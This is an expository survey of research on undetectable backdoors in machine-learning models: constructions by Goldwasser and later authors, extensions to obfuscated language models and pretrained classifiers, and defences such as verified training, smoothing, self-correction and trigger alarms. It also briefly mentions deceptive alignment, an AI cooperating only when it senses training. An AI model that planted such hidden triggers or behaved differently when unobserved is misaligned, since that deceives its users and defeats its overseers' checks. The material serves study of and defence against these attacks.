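Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second white-box construction to show that the method doesn't depend on cosines. Its hidden units are ReLUs, the most familiar kind in modern networks, which output g·x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The classifier averages all the features and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold.

This time the key s is a unit vector with fewer than about √d nonzero entries. The trainer draws the lists g from a distribution stretched slightly along s, so that g·s has variance 1 + θ instead of 1. The key holder activates the backdoor by adding λs to the input, for a suitable number λ.

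For an ordinary input of length 1, g·x has a standard deviation of about 1, and the average feature is about 1/√(2π), or 0.40. Suppose θ = 1 and λ = 2. After the change, the variance is about 1 + 2² × 2 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3 and the average feature rises to 1.20, above any threshold that would be useful for ordinary inputs. The backdoor can turn a "no" into a "yes" but not the reverse.

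Finding s from the weights is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a direction with few nonzero entries along which the data vary unusually much. Its hardness rests on the planted clique conjecture. Among n people, a separate coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then introduce all the members of a group much smaller than √n to one another. The conjecture states that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this has happened.

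The ReLU version is a weak attack. In a network without the backdoor, the average feature is about 0.4 times the length of the input, so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. Someone without the key can raise the average to 0.89 by adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to the input x, compared with 1.20 for the key holder. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the construction.

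### Further training

A customer who can't detect the signature backdoor usually can't remove it by training the model a little further on trusted data either. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the network's output on the training examples. The customer can't produce an input with a valid signature, so the signature check outputs "invalid" on every example. If the check ends in a threshold or a ReLU, small changes to its weights don't alter this output. The gradient for these weights is therefore zero, and training leaves them unchanged, though it may change the rest of the network.

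Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to a theorem about all networks with yes-or-no outputs. They call a network persistent if the gradient of the loss is zero for every weight, so that gradient descent doesn't change the network. Any network N can be converted into a persistent network that computes the same function, is about three times as large and has one more layer. The new network contains three copies of N and outputs their majority vote. Changing a single weight in one copy can't change the majority, because the other two copies outvote it. The voting unit answers "yes" when the votes add up to at least 1.5, and since the sum is always 0 or 3, small changes to this unit's weights don't affect its answer either. No small change to any weight alters the output, so the gradient is zero whatever the loss function and the data.

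This protects the backdoor only against a customer who never looks inside the model. Someone who notices the three copies can delete two of them, or replace the hard yes-or-no steps with smooth ones, and then train as usual. Many customers would also be suspicious of a model that training doesn't change.

Goldwasser and colleagues didn't show that their white-box backdoors survive further training. The honest Fourier-feature algorithm keeps the first layer fixed, so survival is only in question if the customer trains that layer too. In deep networks, ordinary training adjusts every layer and might erase a pattern in the initial weights. Mądry, who works on adversarial training and was not an author, told Quanta Magazine that networks with many layers are hard to reason about because of their "cascading behavior".

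### What it means for certifying robustness

Suppose someone invents a perfect robust training algorithm, whose classifiers are accurate and have no adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer can apply the signature construction to one of these classifiers, h. The resulting classifier h̃ has an adversarial example next to every input, so its robust error is 100%, while that of h is close to zero. Yet no efficient black-box test can tell them apart. If such a test accepts h 99% of the time, it must also accept h̃ practically 99% of the time.

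The hardness results of 2018 and 2019 depended on specially designed data, but the backdoor argument applies to every task and every training algorithm, including future ones, as long as the inputs have room for a signature.

The certificates behind certified accuracy are one kind of white-box test, meaning a test that uses the network's weights. No input to the signature-backdoored classifier could be certified, because each has an adversarial example nearby. This is consistent with the theorem, because the signature backdoor is undetectable only to black-box tests. Extending the argument to white-box tests would require a perfectly robust training algorithm that also has a white-box undetectable backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't provide. Their Fourier-feature backdoor works even when the final layer comes from a method that guarantees robustness. But this guarantee covers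 changes to the features, and a small change to the input can alter all the features at once.

White-box undetectability limits robustness certification for Fourier-feature networks. An efficient certification method that covers changes as large as the backdoor key must reject backdoored networks. It must also reject honestly trained networks almost as often, because otherwise it could be used to detect backdoors. So either the honestly trained networks aren't robust to changes of this size, or no efficient method can certify that they are.

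Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues show that when a finished model comes from an untrusted trainer, no efficient test that only queries it can establish that it is robust, whatever the training algorithm was supposed to be. For two simple training algorithms, no efficient test can rule out a backdoor even by examining all the weights. They summarise these results more broadly, as showing that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions.

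The theorems don't make robust training harder for an honest party. A bank that trains its own classifier with its own random numbers gets whatever robustness its algorithm provides, and nobody holds a backdoor key. The theorems also don't rule out checks that use more than the finished model, such as a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure and drew the random numbers properly. A customer may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, for example by averaging the model's answers over many slightly randomised copies of each input.

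## 2024 to 2026: undetectable backdoors in deep and pretrained networks

The white-box proofs of 2022 depend on knowing the distribution of honest weights. Honest training of a Fourier-feature network samples the hidden-layer weights from a Gaussian distribution, so a dishonest trainer only has to produce weights that look Gaussian. The weights of an ordinary deep network result from many gradient steps, and nobody can write down their distribution. A proof that backdoored weights look like honest ones therefore has no known honest distribution to compare them with. Later work had to define an honest model, and each result is only as convincing as that definition.

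### Obfuscating every model

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, consider a company that trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release to protect its trade secrets and training data. The company converts the network into a Boolean circuit, applies indistinguishability obfuscation, and converts the result back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, any training method followed by these steps can be given a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Neither of the white-box constructions from 2022 had both properties.

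Obfuscation alone can't hide a backdoor, because a backdoored program behaves differently from the honest one on some inputs. Cryptographers have a standard solution. They first add a check that compares the output of a pseudorandom generator with a string the generator can't produce. This check never succeeds, so it doesn't change the program's behaviour, and obfuscation hides it. They then replace the string with one the generator does produce. No efficient test can detect the replacement, but anyone who knows the seed for that string can now make the check succeed.

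This argument starts from an obfuscated honest program and ends with an obfuscated backdoored one. If the honest company released ordinary weights instead, anyone could spot the backdoored model by its obfuscated circuit. So the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits too, which Bogdanov and colleagues criticise as contrived. This kind of obfuscation is also far too slow for real networks, and a customer can refuse obfuscated models.

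Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models, again only in theory. Text has no least significant digits in which to hide a signal, so they assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in harmless-looking text.

### A random first layer that compresses

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proposed a more natural class of honest models. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random m-by-n matrix A, where m is much smaller than n and the entries are drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Training never changes this layer. Engineers use random projections like this because they reduce the size of the data while roughly preserving distances. Training may adjust the later layers, provided they neither stretch nor shrink distances much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as brightness values from 0 to 255.

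A layer that turns 10,000 numbers into 200 has to send many distant inputs to nearly the same point, and the new backdoor exploits this. Its key is a pattern z with an entry of +1 or −1 for each input number, and the network gives x and x + z almost exactly the same output. The 2022 backdoors instead give nearby inputs different outputs, which is hard to do here because no layer stretches distances enough.

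Such pairs are called invariance-based adversarial examples because the network doesn't respond to a change that should affect its output. They could, for example, cause false matches in a system that compares images by their network outputs. They don't help a loan applicant turn a refusal into an approval, since the network treats x + z the same as x.

Suppose n = 10,000 and m = 200. For a typical pattern z, each of the 200 numbers in Az is a sum of 10,000 random terms, with a size of about √n = 100. The chance that all 200 lie within 2 × 10⁻¹³ of zero is tiny, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and on average about 10⁵¹ of them have this property. Honestly trained networks therefore contain such patterns too, though nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The dishonest trainer knows one because they pick the pattern first and then draw the matrix to fit it.

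This procedure favours matrices with more of these patterns than average. If every matrix had the same number of patterns, backdoored matrices would follow exactly the honest distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little enough to keep the statistical distance between the two distributions at order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Statistical distance is the largest advantage any test can have in telling the two apart, however long it runs. The rest of the training is unchanged, so the bound also covers the finished network with all its weights. The proof requires no cryptographic assumption.

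They also show that a simple test, based on the sum of the squares of all the entries of A, nearly reaches this bound. In the example, this sum averages 2,000,000 for an honest matrix and 1,999,800 for a backdoored one, because each of the 200 rows loses about one unit by being almost perpendicular to z. The sum fluctuates by about 2,000 in both cases. A test that labels a matrix backdoored whenever the sum is below 1,999,900 flags 52% of backdoored matrices and 48% of honest ones.

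One matrix thus gives only weak evidence of a backdoor. Someone who inspected 1,000 backdoored models from the same trainer, each with its own matrix, would find the average total about three standard deviations too low.

This guarantee is stronger than computational undetectability because it covers tests with unlimited time, but weaker because √(m/n) shrinks much more slowly than the usual cryptographic definition requires.

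### How much the key is worth

If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could find an input change that leaves the first layer's outputs the same by solving 200 linear equations in 10,000 unknowns. Requiring whole-number inputs makes this a lattice problem. Earlier work had shown that if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find a nonzero whole-number change, with entries of limited size, that moves every first-layer output by noticeably less than 1.

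The later layers extend this protection to the whole network. If an outsider finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs, the inputs must already have been close after the first layer, because the later layers don't shrink distances much. The difference between the inputs then solves the lattice problem.

The lattice result covers only honest matrices, but the outsider attacks a backdoored one, so the proof needs another step. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an attack that works on 1% of backdoored networks would also work on roughly 0.01% of honest ones. Even that success rate would contradict the assumed hardness of the lattice problem.

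They define the strength of a backdoor as the smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest that the key holder has to accept. A key with a strength below 1 is of no use, because an outsider can do better without it. Ignoring constants and small factors, they prove a strength of at least

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · distortion),

where the distortion is the most that the later layers can stretch a distance divided by the least. With n = 10,000, m = 200 and no distortion, this is about 8 × 10¹¹. The advantage is exponential in the compression ratio n/m.

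The guaranteed strength falls quickly with depth, though. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which leave positive numbers alone and multiply negative ones by a small constant, usually 0.01. Each layer can therefore shrink distances by a factor of 100, so in the example the guaranteed strength falls to about 80 with five layers and below 1 with six. With more compression, such as m = √n, the strength remains exponential in m for networks of about n^(1/4) layers.

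The theorem excludes ordinary ReLUs because they turn every negative number into 0 and can therefore map distant inputs to the same output. It also excludes later layers that compress, which rules out a typical classifier with ten outputs. Adding a compressing layer would leave the key working but break the proof that outsiders can't find collisions. The weights also need enough digits to express the tiny numbers in Az, and the common 32-bit format has only about seven.

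Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could also use the key to prove ownership of a model. Anyone could check the claim by running the network on the all-zero input and on z to see whether the outputs nearly agree. Showing z reveals the key, but a zero-knowledge proof would convince a checker without revealing it.

### The Fourier-feature backdoor in practice

Undetectability alone doesn't make a backdoor useful. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the Fourier-feature backdoor of 2022 has strength below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The 2022 paper proved that nobody can tell whether a key exists, but it did not analyse how well an attacker could do without one.

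In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues showed in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the construction can be programmed with standard Python libraries, without specialised cryptographic software. Their main test used 64 input numbers, 10 of which the key changes, and 1,200 hidden units. The backdoored network was about as accurate as an honest one (68.8% against 68.4%). The key flipped the answer on 87% of inputs, and on more than 99% with parameters closer to what the theorem requires.

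However, a random fake key flipped the answer on 49% of inputs. If attempts are roughly independent, an outsider who can query the network with random keys should need only about two attempts per input, so the real key's main advantage in this experiment is that it works on the first attempt.

Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, and none could distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because the tests check for general irregularities, such as weights that don't follow a bell curve, rather than for layers at right angles to a hidden direction. To see whether the tests were too weak, Collins and colleagues compared honest networks with each other and again found no difference. That suggests the tests don't produce false positives, but it doesn't show that they would detect a backdoor.

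The dimensions are also small, with the key involving only 40 coordinates even in the largest setting, far fewer than cryptographers rely on. Collins and colleagues say they didn't choose the sizes with any hardness threshold in mind. Their study confirms that the mechanism works in ordinary code, but the case for undetectability still depends on the hardness of CLWE.

### Collisions in pictures of clothing

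Bogdanov and colleagues tested their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small grayscale images of clothing in ten categories. Their network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place similar images close together. The frozen first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so networks restricted in this way can still learn something useful.

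The paper's example adds a scaled-up version of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding is much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's is. This test isn't very strict, since a good embedding should place a speckled boot near the same boot without speckles. A better test would compare the key's effect with that of a random pattern of equal strength.

The theorem guarantees little at this size. With n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(nm) is about 448, so the guaranteed strength is far below 1. The statistical distance is of order 0.57, which is easily large enough for a test to succeed. Bogdanov and colleagues say they can bring the colliding embeddings orders of magnitude closer together than those of other pictures in the same category, depending on how much statistical undetectability they require. They left the actual statistical distance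 for future work.

They also used a single random layer to compare the key with several algorithms that search for collisions without it. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, adding the key moved the output by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best change that three of these algorithms found moved it by 0.03. A fourth algorithm, designed for lattice problems, also failed to find the key in tests with up to 50 inputs, as long as the key's effect wasn't too small.

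But an honest matrix with 100 columns and 10 rows almost certainly has no pattern with such a tiny effect, so a test with unlimited time could detect the backdoor by searching all the patterns for one. The statistical guarantee therefore doesn't cover the very strong backdoors in these experiments. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can detect them, but they haven't proved it.

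### Pretrained image classifiers

Downloaded networks have usually been trained in the ordinary way, with no frozen layer or obfuscation. Two papers from May 2026 show how to plant backdoors in image classifiers of this kind by changing weights near the output.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2022 construction that relies on sparse PCA. The backdoor is a signal hidden along secret directions with few nonzero entries and covered with random noise. The honest model is the original network with only the noise added. The paper proves that if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one with more than a vanishing advantage, even with access to all the weights.

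They argue that the noisy network can be treated as honest because the noise is too weak to change any of the original network's answers, as long as those answers aren't too close to a tie. A detector that judges networks by their behaviour must therefore accept the noisy network if it accepts the original, and must then accept the backdoored one almost as often. A stricter customer could reject any network whose weights contain noise that training doesn't normally leave there. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that the noisy weights no longer follow a natural distribution.

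Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two categories, such as ships and trucks, and add no noise. The sparse PCA proof doesn't apply because this direction isn't random and someone who knows the method could estimate it. They conjecture that detection is infeasible in practice because trained weights follow an unknown distribution and have strong directions of their own. They also assume that the customer can't train a clean network for comparison. They refer to a "formal guarantee" in their conclusion, but state in their list of limitations that they have no proof of white-box undetectability.

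The table compares the four extensions.

| Source | Honest models | Undetectability | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, obfuscated before release | Computational, white-box | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Proof |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Frozen random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, whole-number inputs | Statistical, white-box | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's advantage | Proof and small experiments |
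| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | Computational, white-box | Sparse PCA is hard; the noise changes no answers | Proof and experiments |
| Eggen and colleagues | Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way | Conjectured, white-box | Detection is infeasible in practice | Experiments |

Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the networks gave 93.5% to 99.6% of altered images the label the attacker wanted. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored networks from clean ones, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

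The backdoored networks were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem. If the noise changes no answers, the noisy network is exactly as accurate as the original, so a loss of several points would be enough to tell the backdoored network from the noisy one. A customer who doesn't know the original accuracy can't use this test, but the loss suggests that at least some of the tested networks are too small, or their noise too strong, for the theorem to describe them well.

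Eggen and colleagues worked with a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. Neural Cleanse, one of the two detection methods they tried, found none of the 16 backdoors. They also showed the same altered pictures to the clean networks, which gives some idea of how much each backdoor adds:

| Network and change of label | Success on clean network | Success on backdoored network |
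|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one type of blood cell to another (basophil to eosinophil) | 0% | 89% |
| Convolutional, ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| Convolutional, deer to horse | 64% | 90% |
| Transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% |

For the blood cells, nearly all of the attack's success comes from the backdoor. For cars and trucks, the altered pictures fool the clean network almost as often as the backdoored one, and the four-point difference is within the margin of error.

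## 2022 to 2026: removing a backdoor without detecting it

A customer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to stop anyone from using one. The customer can supervise the training, average the model's answers over noisy copies of the input, rebuild each answer from the model's answers to other inputs, or flag suspicious inputs. These methods differ mainly in what they need to be outside the attacker's control.

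### Verified training

Cryptographic proofs let a powerful computer prove to a weaker one that it carried out a long calculation correctly. If the bank in the loan example chooses the training algorithm and data, the company can prove that it ran that algorithm on that data. A company that trained the model any other way would almost certainly fail the check.

The proof also has to cover the random numbers, because a trainer can plant some backdoors by tampering with those numbers alone. Two examples are the Fourier-feature backdoor and the one that Bogdanov and colleagues hid in a compressing first layer.

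Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three remedies in 2022. The bank can supply the random numbers, the company can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together in a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple protocol, each server commits to a random string before it sees the other servers' strings. The servers then reveal their strings and add them bit by bit without carrying, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one server is honest.

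Nobody has to examine the weights, so this defence works even against a backdoor that no test can reliably find. But producing the proof takes the company considerably more work than the training itself. The proof shows only that the company followed instructions. Goldwasser and colleagues left open the case where the bank lacks the expertise to write those instructions. The company could then propose an algorithm that installs a signature check and truthfully prove that it ran this algorithm.

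### Averaging over noise

A customer who already has the finished model can try smoothing, which replaces the model's answer at x with its average answer over inputs made by adding random noise of size s to x. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if two inputs are much closer together than s, their smoothed answers are nearly equal, no matter how a malicious trainer built the model. If the true rule and the distribution of inputs are smooth enough, the smoothed model is about as accurate as the original, with an extra error that grows with s. Each smoothed answer takes a constant number of queries to the original model.

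Suppose a model scores loan applications from 0 to 1 by the amount requested, and the bank approves scores above 0.5. Without the backdoor, a request for $50,000 scores 0.3, and the score falls steadily as the amount rises. The backdoor gives a score of 1 to any whole-dollar amount that ends in 37, so an applicant who asks for $50,037 gets the loan.

Now suppose the bank averages the scores over all amounts within s = $5,000 of the request. Only one amount in a hundred ends in 37, so the average is about 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307, and the bank refuses the loan. Moving the request by $37 replaces at most 37 of the 10,000 amounts in the averaging window, so it can't change the average by more than about 0.004, whatever scores the model gives.

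Smoothing reduces accuracy where the true rule changes abruptly. If the correct score is 1 up to $50,000 and 0 above that, the smoothed score at $48,000 is 0.7.

A trainer who knows s can build a wider backdoor. If the model gives a score of 1 to every amount from $90,000 to $100,000, the smoothed score at $95,000 is still 1. The bank would probably notice this, because the applicant has to change the request by $45,000 and many ordinary applications fall in the same range. With hundreds of input numbers, both problems are easier to avoid, since a large region can contain almost no ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a trainer can adapt the signature backdoor in this way by adding an error-correcting code, so that the model can read the signature despite the noise. The key holder then has to make changes much larger than s without anyone noticing. The trainer can also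 exploit the type of noise, for example by changing a few coordinates a lot when the noise changes every coordinate a little.

Smoothing doesn't help against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which gives two distant inputs, x and x + z, almost the same output. The first layer is linear and maps z almost to zero, so adding the same noise to both inputs leaves their outputs almost equal. Averaging over the noise, as smoothing does, therefore gives almost equal results too.

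Some attackers don't need to alter an input. A company that wants to protect certain people might sell a tax authority a model that flags suspicious returns. The company can make the model give the wrong answer everywhere near those people's returns while hardly changing its overall accuracy. Averaging the model's answers over nearby points then also gives the wrong answer.

### Rebuilding the answer from random points

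In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use this tax example to argue for querying the model at points drawn from the whole distribution instead. They compare their method to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The method goes back to work on program self-correction in the 1980s.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 37 + 85 reliably, a user can pick a random number u, say 50, and have the program compute 37 + 50 and 85 − 50. The program then adds the results, 87 and 35, to get 22. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gives a wrong answer when asked for 37 + 85 directly.

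This works because addition is randomly self-reducible, meaning that anyone who can solve random instances can solve every instance. A backdoored model resembles the faulty program in that it must be right on most inputs, or the customer would reject it. But the attacker chooses the inputs on which the model is wrong, and the customer's random queries will mostly miss them.

#### Linear and polynomial rules

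Suppose the correct label is close to a linear function of n numbers, and inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. The customer wants the label of an input x\*, which the attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues draw two points on a line through x\* so that each point, on its own, is uniformly distributed over the region. The model is probably right at both points, and two values determine a linear function along the line, so the customer can estimate the label at x\*. Splitting x\* into u and x\* − u, as in the addition example, doesn't work here because x\* − u may lie outside the region.

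For example, let x\* be the centre of a ball of radius 1. If the model answers 14.9 at distance 0.98 from the centre and 15.0 at distance 1, the function rises by 5 per unit, so its value at x\* is 10. The customer repeats this along other lines through x\* and takes the median, without ever using the model's own answer at x\*. A minority of bad pairs can't move the median far.

However, this method amplifies small errors. If the answer at 0.98 had been 14.91, the estimate would have been 10.5, so an error of 0.01 would have become an error of 0.5. Most points in a high-dimensional ball lie close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half of them are more than 99.3% of the way out, so the two points on the line are usually close together and far from x\*. In general, errors grow by a factor of order n. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) on most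 inputs. For n = 1,000 and δ = 1, that is 1/20,000.

In return, the customer needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes order n examples. The attacker can still place the answer anywhere within the margin δ. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version that uses some labelled examples removes any systematic bias and reduces the growth factor from n to n^0.9, which for n = 1,000 is a drop from 1,000 to about 500, ignoring constants.

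For polynomials of degree d, the same method uses d + 1 points on each line. The growth factor is of order (nd²)^d, or 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2, again ignoring constants. Any method that must recover the true value will have some growth of this kind. For example, in a ball of 10,000 dimensions, the polynomial 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre, is 1 at the centre but below 0.01 on all but about one in 7 × 10²¹ inputs. A customer whose model outputs 0 everywhere can't tell whether the true rule is 0 or this polynomial.

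#### Rules made of a few parities

Goldwasser and colleagues also cover some yes-or-no rules on strings of n bits, provided that all strings are equally likely. Write each bit as +1 or −1. Every rule is then a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. The majority of three bits, for instance, is

½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc.

The method works if every nonzero weight has size at least τ, which is ½ here. If a model gets this rule wrong on one input in a thousand, no weight can shift by more than 0.002, wherever the attacker puts the errors. The four large weights therefore stay large, and the others stay near zero.

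The Goldreich-Levin algorithm, published in 1989, finds the parities with large weights by querying the model. The customer keeps only the list of these parities, discards the model, and estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, so the attacker cannot influence the result.

This can be much faster than learning from scratch. For rules that depend on log₂ n of the bits, a standard learning method takes time of order n^(log₂ n), which is about 6 × 10¹⁴ for n = 128, and theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. The removal method takes polynomial time because the customer can query the suspect model on chosen inputs, while learning from scratch uses only random examples. But the theorem requires the suspect model's error to be at most (τ/12)². For n = 128, these rules have τ = 1/64, so the model must be wrong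 on fewer than two inputs in a million.

#### What the guarantee rests on

For all these classes, security means that the cleaned answers are essentially those of an ideal model that is accurate and doesn't depend on the suspect one. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the customer can check with random labelled examples. The customer must also trust that the true labels come from nature, not the attacker, and follow a rule of the assumed form.

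Some assumption of this sort is necessary, because if the labels follow no pattern, the answers at other points contain no information about x\*, and removing a backdoor is no easier than learning from scratch. The assumptions used in the proofs so far are far from realistic for image recognition. Photographs aren't spread uniformly over all possible arrays of pixels, and nobody knows a low-degree polynomial that separates cats from dogs. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and say that finding broader, more realistic families of data is a central task.

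### An alarm for single inputs

In 2024 researchers at the Alignment Research Center studied a defender who leaves the model as it is and tries to recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier f from a known class.
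2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f and a random input, or f\* and x\*. The defender has to say which.

The defender is given the classifier's full description and can run the classifier on random inputs, but is not given the correct labels. A class is defendable if some defender wins almost every time.

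It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x\*. For example, if each classifier in the class answers "yes" on exactly one input, an attacker who saw x\* first could make f answer "yes" only on x\*, and f\* only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would see a classifier that answers "yes" on one input, together with an unrelated input on which it answers "no", so even a defender with unlimited computing power could only guess.

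#### Unlimited defenders and VC dimension

With unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of losing is proportional to εd, up to a maximum of one half, where ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker can change and d is the VC dimension of the class. Defence therefore works if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender gets this result by relearning the classifier. Suppose d = 10 and the attacker changes at most one input in 100,000. The defender draws about 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the classifier it received, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. The chance that the sample contains an input the attacker changed is at most about 20%. If it doesn't, the sampled labels all match f, and the prediction is wrong with probability at most 0.05%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the classifier's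 label. Its overall chance of losing is about 0.15%.

If ε is about 1/d or larger, the attacker can use d equally likely inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Changing one label then produces another function in the class, so the result doesn't look unusual.

#### Efficient defenders

If an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn a class, an efficient defender can use it in the same way. Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but infeasible to learn when programs may consult a shared random function, so the reverse is false, at least in that setting.

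If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender for polynomial-size circuits does noticeably better than guessing. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function. It plants the backdoor by flipping the output on x\* and replacing the secret key with a "punctured" key, which works on every other input but doesn't reveal the original output on x\*. Obfuscation hides the replacement, so an efficient defender given the program and an input can't tell whether the output is the original one. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so no efficient detector works for all networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but that trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense.

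Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the bits the tree reads and flag the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change the output on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. If x\* reaches a leaf after k questions in f and k′ questions in f\*, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to all those questions. These are at least 1/2^(k+k′) of all inputs, so k + k′ must be at least 40. The probability that a random input needs 20 or more questions in an honest tree is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. Since x\* is random, k is almost certainly below 20, and k′ must then be above 20. An alarm set at 20 questions therefore catches the trigger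 and almost never goes off by mistake, and it takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the classifier reached its answer. They are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only when it sees signs that it is in training. Learning the model again would be an unsatisfying defence there, since a similar learning process may have produced the deception. But mechanistic defences are rare. Even for Boolean formulas, checking each gate for unusual inputs can fail, because an attacker can write the backdoor so that every gate receives only common input patterns. Kearns and Valiant showed that formulas are hard to learn, and it is an open question whether an efficient defender exists for them.

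### Choosing a defence

| Defence | What the user must know or have | Cost | Attacker it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified training | The algorithm, the data, and properly drawn random numbers | A proof that takes considerably more work than training | A trainer who departs from the algorithm or rigs the random numbers |
| Smoothing | A limit on how far the attacker can move an input | A few queries per answer, and some accuracy | Anyone restricted to changes much smaller than the noise |
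| Self-correction | The form of the true rule and the distribution of inputs | Few queries per answer for linear rules, but much larger errors | Any trainer whose model is accurate enough on average, even one who chooses the input |
| Alarm for triggers | The full model, and a class that is easy to learn or has a special defence | From one run of the model to repeated learning | An attacker who can't choose the trigger |

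The two proposals from 2024 make nearly opposite assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the data distribution, and Christiano and colleagues assume the reverse. The loan company alters applications after planting the backdoor, so it chooses its inputs, and the alarm of Christiano and colleagues isn't guaranteed to catch it. Self-correction would stop the company only if creditworthiness followed one of the simple rules. Verified training with trustworthy random numbers is the most general protection for a bank that can specify how its network is trained, but it doesn't protect someone who downloads a finished network.

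The 2022 paper and the two from 2024 prove theorems about these defences, but none tests a defence on a large network. Other researchers have used smoothing successfully against ordinary adversarial examples, but that doesn't show it withstands a trainer who prepared for it. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the 2026 backdoors of Eggen and colleagues survived several defences applied after training. Those experiments used image classifiers, and the proofs for self-correction don't cover their data.

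## 2018 to 2026: what practitioners took from the theory

The best-documented effect of the theory on practice is in robust training, where the groups that added unlabelled images credited a theorem. Its effect on people who write security guidance or check finished models is harder to establish. Several of them now say that no test can prove a model safe, which resembles the 2022 theorem about backdoors, but they could have reached that view by watching one defence after another fail since 2017. Their citations and stated reasons are therefore better evidence of influence than agreement alone.

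### The NIST taxonomy

NIST, the American standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to give later standards and guides a common vocabulary. Following the taxonomy is voluntary. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has authors from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security.

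Vassilev and colleagues cite several theorems, mostly about the limits of detection. Tramèr showed that detecting slightly altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that no detector can learn to flag unfamiliar inputs reliably if these overlap with familiar ones. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a 2023 result on the limits of screening a language model's outputs, an impossibility result for watermarks (hidden marks that identify machine-made content), and the 2022 backdoor paper.

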